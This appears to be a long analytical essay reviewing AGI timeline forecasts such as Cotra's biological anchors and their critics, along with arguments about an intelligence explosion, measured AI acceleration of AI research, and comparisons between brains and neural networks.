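GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alexander estimates that AGI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more. Starting from 2020, training compute would grow that much by about 2042 at the assumed rate of 0.556 orders of magnitude per year, or by about 2032 at the observed rate of 1.029. Neither rate can continue forever, because spending on AI can't outgrow the world economy, and a model that lets growth slow down will give later dates.

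Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. Her main mistake was to expect algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI finds that better training techniques and data reduce the cost of developing a model by a factor of about three each year. Correcting her efficiency estimate alone would cut the 22 years to about 13, while correcting everything else would cut them only to about 18.

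Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a network from 2019 needed 44 times less computing than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. Matching a 2012 image network had also become an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

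Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the evidence for it was thin, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs like this one.

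### How much the biology mattered

Alexander says the extreme anchors cancel out. If you keep only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days, the forecast barely changes. The table shows how long effective compute, growing at a constant rate, would take to rise from GPT-3's level to each anchor.

| Anchor | FLOP | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
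|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | 2 | 1 |
| Network, one-second examples | 10²⁹ | 11 | 6 |
| Network, one-hour examples | 4 × 10³² | 17 | 9 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 19 | 10 |
| Network, one-year examples | 3 × 10³⁶ | 24 | 13 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |

An error in the growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in an anchor, which enters the calculation only once. If the brain needs a thousand times more FLOP/s than Cotra assumed, the forecast date is about five years later at the slower growth rate and three years later at the faster one. If algorithmic progress is underestimated by a factor of 2.3 a year, the error grows to a factor of about 18 million after 20 years.

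This makes the date fairly insensitive to the biological estimates, but they could still be wrong, and the lowest ones already look wrong. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and did not transform the economy. At the observed growth rate, effective compute reached the one-second anchor in 2026. Alexander also rules that anchor out, because models can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. His evidence doesn't quite test the anchor, because Cotra's one second is how long a network must wait for feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it can do afterwards.

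The higher anchors are harder to check, but one attempt suggests that the biology contributed more to the error than Alexander allows. It involves Davidson's model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, which took the requirement for AGI from biological anchors and added the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research before they can do all of it. Davidson estimated that a system able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. According to Alexander, Davidson's changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

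In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and replaced its biological estimate of the compute required. Alexander reports that the model then gave a date of about 2030. To get the new requirement, Crox estimated that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and extrapolated to a system that could do everything. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Faster growth alone moved the model's forecast from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032.

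By this calculation, the biological estimate added at least as much error as the growth rate. The evidence against the biological estimate is weaker, though. Researchers can measure how fast effective compute has grown, but Crox's 2.5% is close to a guess, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible.

David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another weakness in Cotra's forecast in a comment on Alexander's review, which Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient a machine would be than the brain. Her estimate was about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300 times, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons between nature and engineering, such as how much worse a dialysis machine is than a kidney and how much better a solar panel is than a leaf. Schneider-Joseph notes that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine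 learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

He is right that a kidney can't show how good the algorithms of a particular year are. The size of the resulting error is unknown, but removing all 2.5 orders of magnitude would bring the forecast date forward by only two to five years. The more serious problem is that the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020, and nobody had measured how far algorithms lagged behind the brain that year. Alexander wondered whether everyone who had discussed the model had missed this.

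### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks forecasting AGI from biological estimates could not have worked, whatever the inputs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, he argues that brains and computers use energy so differently that nobody would predict AGI will arrive when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts. He says they also use computation differently, but we know less about how, and he thinks this ignorance makes a comparison based on computation look better than it is.

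He argued that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. The brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but engineers would use a different method. He expected them to keep finding methods that need less computing, so a forecast that assumed the methods of 2020 would predict too late a date.

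He tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If the computing required had halved every two to three years since 2006, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing. He thought this absurd, because in 2006 researchers couldn't yet get very deep networks to learn, however much computing they had.

The test identified the input that later proved most wrong. The 20-watt analogy is less convincing, because adding electricity doesn't make a computer more intelligent, whereas adding computation to the training of neural networks has improved them fairly predictably. Cotra was also estimating the computation needed for a particular method, training a large network, which developers went on to use. Computation was therefore a sensible thing to measure, though her anchors could still be far off.

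Yudkowsky's own expectations have a mixed record. He guessed that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models using that design have improved enormously since then, but developers have also changed how they train and use it, so this isn't an exact test of his guess. He was right that the 2050 forecast would come to look too late. He reasoned that either current methods would succeed soon or someone would find a better one before 2050, and Alexander accepts this argument. It implies that the forecast was probably too late but doesn't give a date, and Yudkowsky thinks no one can forecast the date more than about two years ahead.

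He also cites a joke rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, which almost exactly matches Cotra's median. A reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that hardly any other study of algorithmic progress existed, so Cotra had little freedom to choose that number. The reader answered that Cotra moved her median up to about 2040 in 2022 by changing several other inputs, so the model could have given an earlier date.

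### A dispute about the partial defence

Alexander defends much of the model. It correctly treated computing as the driver of progress, and he thinks no change since 2020 has been big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

One critic replied that the cancelling anchors are a reason for suspicion. If an economist forecast growth of 2.5% after averaging in a small chance that the Second Coming ends all work and a small chance that aliens share their technology, the extremes might balance, but a finance minister would doubt the rest of the forecast. The critic thought that a sum made up almost entirely of worms should have raised similar doubts.

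The criticism is fair when the evolution anchor is used to estimate how much computation engineers need, and averaging doesn't fix the problem. But the middle anchor, which estimates the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, doesn't depend on the worms, so rejecting it requires a separate argument.

The critic also argued that a new paradigm had arrived in about 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had considered this change and thought it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. The change is real, and Cotra's model leaves it out because it counts only the computing used in training. But reasoning at length added to what large trained networks could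 do and didn't replace them, so it is at most a mild version of what Yudkowsky predicted.

### What forecasters use in 2026

Leading forecasters still project effective compute, as Cotra did, but they have mostly stopped using the brain to estimate how much of it AGI will need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* praises brain-based forecasts for a "surprisingly good track record" but bases its own estimate on the performance of AI systems, which it treats as better evidence. Its main source is a series of tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts.

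AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in the year the group added measures of how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites similar evidence: revenue, METR's results, AI's part in building AI, and a mathematical breakthrough. Unlike these forecasts, GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, uses Cotra's method to set the computing requirement, and it gives a date of 2034 with its middle settings.

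Nobody knows what length of task or amount of revenue corresponds to AGI, just as nobody knew which biological anchor to believe. But forecasters can check these newer measures against new systems every few months, which they can't do with a count of synapses.

Estimates of the brain's computation are still useful for comparing people with machines. In August 2026 Cotra considered how efficiently Claude had learned to play a Pokémon game, which it finished in about 50 hours. She estimated that a ten-year-old's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a leading model uses roughly 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each chunk of text. A model that produces 50 chunks a second would use about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, one-fiftieth of the rate for the child's brain. She concluded that Claude was the more efficient learner, though the comparison leaves out the computing used to train Claude before the game.

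## Does evolved intelligence count against an intelligence explosion?

Projections of effective compute must assume how fast algorithms will improve. As AI systems take over the work of improving algorithms, that rate depends more on how capable the systems already are. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would bring the next one sooner. Critics of the idea say human history shows that better minds don't set off such a process, while some defenders cite the same history as evidence that they can.

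### Good's argument and three kinds of growth

I. J. Good argued that a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" would also be better than people at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

The argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out how much better each machine would be than the last and how long it would take to build. Improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little. If the first adds half a unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches one unit.

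A simple model makes the missing quantity explicit:

rate of improvement = *c* × *A*^*p*

*A* is the system's current ability and *c* is a constant that sets the starting speed. The power *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. When ability doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^*p*, but the next doubling requires twice the gain, so it takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. The table shows the total time needed if the first doubling takes a year.

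| Ability, compared with the start | Years if *p* = ½ | Years if *p* = 1 | Years if *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 times | 4.4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 32 times | 11.2 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 1,024 times | 74.8 | 10 | 1.998 |

With a power of ½, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. With a power of 1, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes the same time. With a power of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, an infinite number would fit into two years. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the power is greater than 1. Physical limits would stop any real system before then, so the model describes a burst of progress towards some ceiling.

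Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, agrees with Kelly that there is little evidence for exponential self-improvement, partly because it would probably require more hardware. But steady or irregular growth could still be dangerous if it became too fast for people to follow.

### Chollet and Chiang on what a better brain can do

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), the AI researcher François Chollet says the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. In his own summary, quoted in the blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He says the bottleneck is now our environment rather than our brain, and that most human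 intelligence is stored in civilisation. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve little, because the rest of the system would limit it.

According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to grow linearly as civilisation and AI advance, just as other scientific achievements have. But whether progress looks linear depends on how we measure it. If ability doubles every year, it grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly. Chollet's comparison with science is stronger if we also count the inputs. If steady progress takes more and more scientists, each one is contributing less, and a self-improving AI might face the same diminishing returns.

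The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a different argument in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 essay for The New Yorker. He imagines recursive self-improvement among people, measuring intelligence by IQ. Someone clever enough would work out how to make another person cleverer, and that person would do the same for someone else. Clever people have never managed this. Chiang says that self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to his essay, mostly accepts this point.

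His observation shows that a mind can be highly intelligent without being able to produce a more intelligent one. But it is a poor test of what AI systems can do, because people have almost no way to redesign a brain. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain or a way to rewrite its connections, and an experiment on the next generation would take decades. AI developers, by contrast, can read and change every connection strength in a model, then test the result.

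People have changed the brains of some animals, for example by selectively breeding guppies. Our failure to make one another smarter may therefore be due more to a lack of tools, time and permission than to diminishing returns.

### How much of human success is culture

Anthropologists have evidence for Chiang's view that civilisation improves itself. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, credits our species' success mainly to cumulative culture, in which people copy skills from one another, occasionally improve them, and pass them on. After many generations, a group has tools and knowledge that none of its members could have invented alone. European explorers have starved in places where local people fed themselves well, because the explorers hadn't learned how to find and prepare the food.

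A comparison of apes and children suggests that evolution equipped us for this kind of learning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging quantities, but much better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children differ from apes mainly in specialised skills for taking part in a culture, not in general intelligence.

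The study doesn't rule out that human brains are better than ape brains at physical reasoning, because the children it tested were two years old and far from fully developed. Adults can solve physical problems that no chimpanzee can, but they have also had years of teaching, so comparing them with chimpanzees wouldn't separate the effects of brains from those of culture. The chimpanzees may also have been at a disadvantage on the social tests, because they had to learn from humans rather than from other chimpanzees.

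### Yudkowsky on the jump from apes to people

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that a better brain can have enormous effects. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky calls this a "good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

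Yudkowsky argues that modest changes to our ancestors' brains had disproportionately large effects. Their brains tripled in volume, while their technology went from simple stone tools to spacecraft. If each gain in ability had been much harder to evolve than the last, progress should have stalled. He infers that returns to better brains did not diminish sharply over this range.

He also says that the civilisation of 2017 would seem almost magical to people in 1517. That example supports Chollet at least as well, because 500 years is only about 20 generations, too few for evolution to have changed the brain much. Most of the difference between 1517 and 2017 must have come from knowledge, tools and institutions.

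The evolution of the brain wasn't a self-improvement loop either, because our ancestors didn't design their descendants' brains. So even if a small change in the brain greatly changed what people could do, we can't use it to work out *p*. Cooking may be a partial exception. If Herculano-Houzel is right that cooked food supplied the energy for more neurons, our ancestors' intelligence did help later brains to grow, but that feedback took many thousands of years and acted through natural selection.

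Another objection, from Kaura, is that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Suppose natural selection improved imitation because imitating others helped individuals fit into a group, and imitation later made complex toolmaking possible. Toolmaking would then appear to leap forward, although nothing had been selecting for it. A breeder selecting for toolmaking from the start would probably have noticed the value of imitation earlier and made steadier progress.

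AI developers are more like the breeder, because they test their systems on useful tasks and try to improve the results. The jump from apes to people is therefore weak evidence that AI will make a similar jump. AI could still progress quickly, since a breeder who selects for the right thing can work much faster than natural selection.

Two other critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the comparison with species altogether. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, objects to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compares it to electricity and the internet, which had large effects but did not act as rivals to humanity. That comparison may describe AI's effects on society well, but neither electricity nor the internet could research how to improve itself.

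### What changes when minds can be copied

If human success comes mostly from culture, a brilliant AI that worked alone might achieve no more than a brilliant person stranded without books or tools. But large language models start with much of what people have written down, and they don't have to work alone.

Copying a trained model avoids one of the slowest parts of human culture, teaching newcomers, because the copy already has everything the original learned. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) estimates that automating AI research and development could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working at the frontier. Henrich's account implies that larger, better connected groups accumulate knowledge faster, so it can also support the case for an intelligence explosion.

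However, a million copies of one model may have much less variety than a million people. If 100 researchers each try a different idea with a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. If they are copies that all try the same idea, the chance remains 1%. Developers can give copies different instructions and information, but shared training may still leave them with the same blind spots. Copies also can't automatically share what they learn on the job, because it stays mostly in each copy's own notes.

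In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025), an engineer writing in a biology journal, calls Good's prediction "logically possible but biologically implausible". Like Jaeger, Hossaini argues that machines would first need the self-maintaining agency of living things. But a company can give a machine the goal of building a better model and supply the electricity and chips.

Biologists can help establish how much of human achievement comes from brains and how much from learning from others. They can also test whether a small change in how animals learn has large effects. But no species has ever deliberately redesigned the brains of its successors, so the evidence for estimating *p* has to come from AI research.

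### How much AI research AI now does

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

The best public estimate of the resulting speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change,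 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

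Other figures point in the same direction. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

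Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms had been contributing half of it, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress while training compute kept growing at its old rate. If they had been contributing two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

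Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important, so that:

progress in algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in both steps and gets a range of roughly four to nine times. She then raises the figure to about ten, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI was making them about 12 times as productive, which is close to her result, though people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

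The 26% figure can't account for this by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, researchers would finish only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To make them ten times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the other 74% more than sevenfold.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

A doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain. Companies have gone from getting little help from AI to getting a lot, which would speed up research even if *p* were below one. In a runaway process, the pace would keep rising as the systems improved, for example from 2 to 4 and then 8 times the original rate. If it stayed at 2, progress would be fast but there would be no explosion. Cotra notes that even staying at 2 would require more and more help from AI, because each new improvement is harder to find.

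*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) tries to estimate the strength of the loop from past progress by comparing how fast AI software was improving with how fast the research effort behind it was growing. Suppose software doubles in efficiency every year while research effort doubles every two years. Each doubling of effort then brings two doublings of efficiency. If AI systems take over the research and each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, progress will speed up. If each doubling of effort brought only half a doubling of efficiency, progress would slow down.

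Eth and Davidson found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies that the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate. But they measured effort by the number of human researchers, so some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from growth in the computing power available for experiments.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer and futurist Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and argues that there was no sign of acceleration. His essay came out in September, before METR published its findings, and Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models than in Anthropic's internal ones. METR's result weakens Naam's claim about acceleration, but it doesn't show that his estimate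 of the loop's strength is wrong. Naam himself says the question needs better data.

Computing power may become the bottleneck. Under Cotra's formula, 100 times as much research labour would make progress ten times as fast with the same computing. If every new idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, extra researchers would eventually add nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the observed doubling rules out the strongest version of this view, in which a shortage of computing should already have prevented most of the speed-up. The shortage could still plausibly matter later. He became much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

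Training time is another constraint. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however good its researchers are. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could shorten training. If every generation halved the training time, the runs would take 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and any number of them would fit into six months. But companies have often used efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to finish training sooner, and each new model also needs testing.

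### Research without an answer key

METR's finding mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, but research also requires choosing questions and judging whether a result matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

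This is direct evidence that the agents they tested could not do a researcher's whole job. It is compatible with a large speed-up, because people can choose the questions while AI does most of the other work. If choosing questions and judging results took 10% of a researcher's time and AI couldn't help with either, the researcher could become at most ten times as productive. Cotra infers a speed-up of about that size, so either these tasks take less than 10% of the time or AI already helps with them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

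They take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but they expect people and organisations to limit its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Chollet's point about the environment is stronger for drug development than for AI research, because software experiments can run as fast as the available computers allow, while a trial can't finish until patients have had time to respond to the drug.

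## When knowledge of evolved minds carries over to machines

A finding about brains or animals carries over to a machine if whatever caused it in the animal is also present in the machine. The cause may be the laws of physics, the task, the resources needed to build and run the system, or the process that selects it.

Limits set by physics carry over, as the Landauer limit does, but the minimum width of an axon doesn't.

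A finding can also carry over when an animal and a machine share a task. An animal looking for food and a program searching a database both have to decide when to give up on one place and try the next, and the same calculation gives the best time for both. Findings can carry over in the same way when the two share a limit, such as a limited supply of energy. Saving energy is important for a crow and a battery-powered robot, but much less so for a data centre that can buy more electricity.

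Applying a finding with several causes, such as Hofman's limit on brain size, to a machine requires redoing the calculation with the machine's own numbers.

### Why an engineer might do better than evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for drugs and other ways of enhancing people. If a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? If there is a good answer, an engineer may be able to do better than evolution. The same test is useful for machines. Bostrom and Sandberg give three kinds of answer.

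The trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. The brain uses about 60% of a newborn's energy, which was a serious problem when food was scarce. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and caesarean sections have partly removed the limit that the birth canal set on head size. A somewhat larger brain might therefore be worth having now, even if it would have been harmful 100,000 years ago.

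Another answer is that engineers have different goals. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a device for collecting rain. The technician has a different goal from the car's designers, so doesn't need to be better than them. Kaura's point that engineers can leave out much of what a brain needs is an answer of this kind.

The remaining answer is that evolution can't reach some designs. Cells build with proteins, in water, using fairly weak chemical forces. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but can't join them into continuous metal, and Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably couldn't have produced fast silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck. Losing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so natural selection can't easily eliminate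 it in small steps.

Evolution is also slow. If a gene raises fitness by a fraction *s*, it spreads from 0.01% of a population to half of it in roughly:

generations = 9.2 / *s*

A genetic variant with a reproductive advantage of 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread through a population, or about 230,000 years in humans. Even with an advantage of 10%, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. A developer who finds a better training method can use it in the next model.

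Bostrom and Sandberg caution that evolution may have achieved the same effect by other means. It couldn't make chips, but it did make neurons, so the absence of silicon in animals doesn't show that silicon is better for thinking. Engineers have to demonstrate silicon's advantage for each ability. They have done so for arithmetic and for copying what a system has learned, but not for learning a first language from as few words as a child hears.

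### What birds show about aircraft

Cang and Zador drew different lessons from comparing AI with aircraft. The conditions for transfer help to show which lessons the comparison supports.

Birds and aircraft share the same physics. The lift on a wing is:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. If a bird or an airliner doubled in length, width and height, it would be eight times as heavy but have only four times the wing area. With the same wing shape and angle, it would have to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up.

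Birds and aircraft obey the same equation, but they do different tasks under different constraints. A bird has to grow from an egg, find its own food and land on a branch, and it flies with muscles. An airliner burns tonnes of fuel and uses a long runway. The heaviest living birds that can fly weigh about 20 kilograms, while a large airliner can weigh more than 10,000 times as much. An engineer who had taken the weight of birds as a limit on aircraft would have been badly wrong.

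The comparison therefore supports the view that a machine can do what an animal does without copying its parts, and that a limit observed in animals may come from their materials or way of life. It doesn't show that engineers will succeed, or how soon. Aircraft designers could calculate lift and measure it in a wind tunnel, but nobody has an equation for intelligence. *The human brain may not be such a great model* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) reports that researchers want a theory that covers both brains and machines but have "a muddle of details" instead. Without such a theory, they can't tell in advance which features of the brain are essential, like wings, and which a machine can do without, like feathers.

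Engineers have had to find out by trying which features of brains are useful in machines. The Transmitter lists several ideas that AI took from neuroscience, including networks modelled on the visual cortex and a training method that switches off units at random, much as synapses sometimes fail. Transformers later left out recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into itself and are common in brains.

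### Whether brains and AI models find the same solutions

Researchers can also look for shared principles by comparing what brains and artificial networks learn. If a network built without copying the brain represents images or sentences in a similar way to the brain, a likely reason is that both perform the same task.

Researchers usually give people and a model the same images or text. They fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity, then test it on data they didn't use for fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1.

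Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of the image model DINOv3 and compared them with brain scans of eight people, who each saw 10,000 scenes, and with magnetic recordings of four people. The largest model's average correlation across the scanned brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, when it reached 0.45 at the best spot. Squared, the correlations after training correspond to less than 1% of the variation on average and about 20% at the best spot.

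The model matched the brain's order of processing much better than the average score suggests. Its early layers best predicted the brain's first responses to an image, and its later layers best predicted later responses, with a correlation of 0.96 between layer and timing. The match improved with larger models, longer training, and training on ordinary photographs instead of the same number of satellite or microscope images. Raugel and colleagues varied the task and the data separately, so this is good evidence that both shape what a network learns.

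*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The features that best matched human brains were the ones the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared features barely lowered its similarity to the brain. Since such different networks share these features with the brain, some ways of representing images probably suit many systems that deal with the visual world.

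Studies of language have found similar results. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, found that the activity of language models predicted brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, recorded directly from the brains of ten epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They analysed signals from 160 electrodes and tested models with 82 million to 70 billion adjustable numbers. Larger models predicted brain activity better, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 billion.

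### Why a better model can be a worse match

A machine can also improve by becoming less like a brain. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared hundreds of vision networks with recordings from a visual area of monkeys' brains. For years, networks that were better at naming the objects in photographs also better predicted how the monkeys' neurons responded. The trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, when the best networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. A 2023 network that outperformed people at the task matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

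Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks increasingly relied on other clues, such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the match with the monkeys' neurons improved.

These results seem to conflict with those of Raugel and colleagues, who found that larger models matched the brain better. But Raugel and colleagues compared models of one design, trained without labels, with scans of people, while Linsley and colleagues compared many designs with neurons in one part of a monkey's brain. Larger size could improve the match within one family of models even while the pursuit of accuracy makes it worse across the whole field. Either way, a network can recognise objects as well as a person without seeing as a primate does.

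### What a brain score can hide

A language model can score highly at predicting brain activity for a trivial reason. An influential study of 43 models by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the language model GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-examined that study in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The original study had put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so activity during one sentence predicts activity during the next well, whatever the words are.

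Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no information about language and represented sentences as similar only if they were close together in the same passage. It did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When the researchers tested only on passages left out of the fitting data, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed well above zero, so part of its match with the recordings was real. Many other studies avoid this mistake, including the one by Hong and colleagues, who tested their models on separate stretches of the podcast.

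Word length can cause a similar problem. Toneva's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) explains why models trained only on text can predict activity in the brain's hearing areas. Longer written words usually have more sounds when spoken, and the models contain information about the number of letters. When her team removed that information from a model, it could no longer predict that activity.

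Researchers also disagree about what explains the real part of the match between brains and language models. One explanation is that both predict the next word. But Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that the parts of a model that were best at predicting words were worse than other parts at predicting brain activity. They think the models match brains because the models capture many features of language.

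In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Language models predicted activity in much the same brain areas in all three languages, but the choice of model layer made little difference. Models that take context into account weren't consistently better than simple lists of word meanings. They conclude that the match is robust but gives little information about whether brains and models compute in the same way.

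The recording method may explain some of the disagreement about layers. The scanner used in that study took one image every two seconds, and a listener hears several words in that time. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* used electrodes, which record faster, and found that the order of a model's layers followed the timing of activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language.

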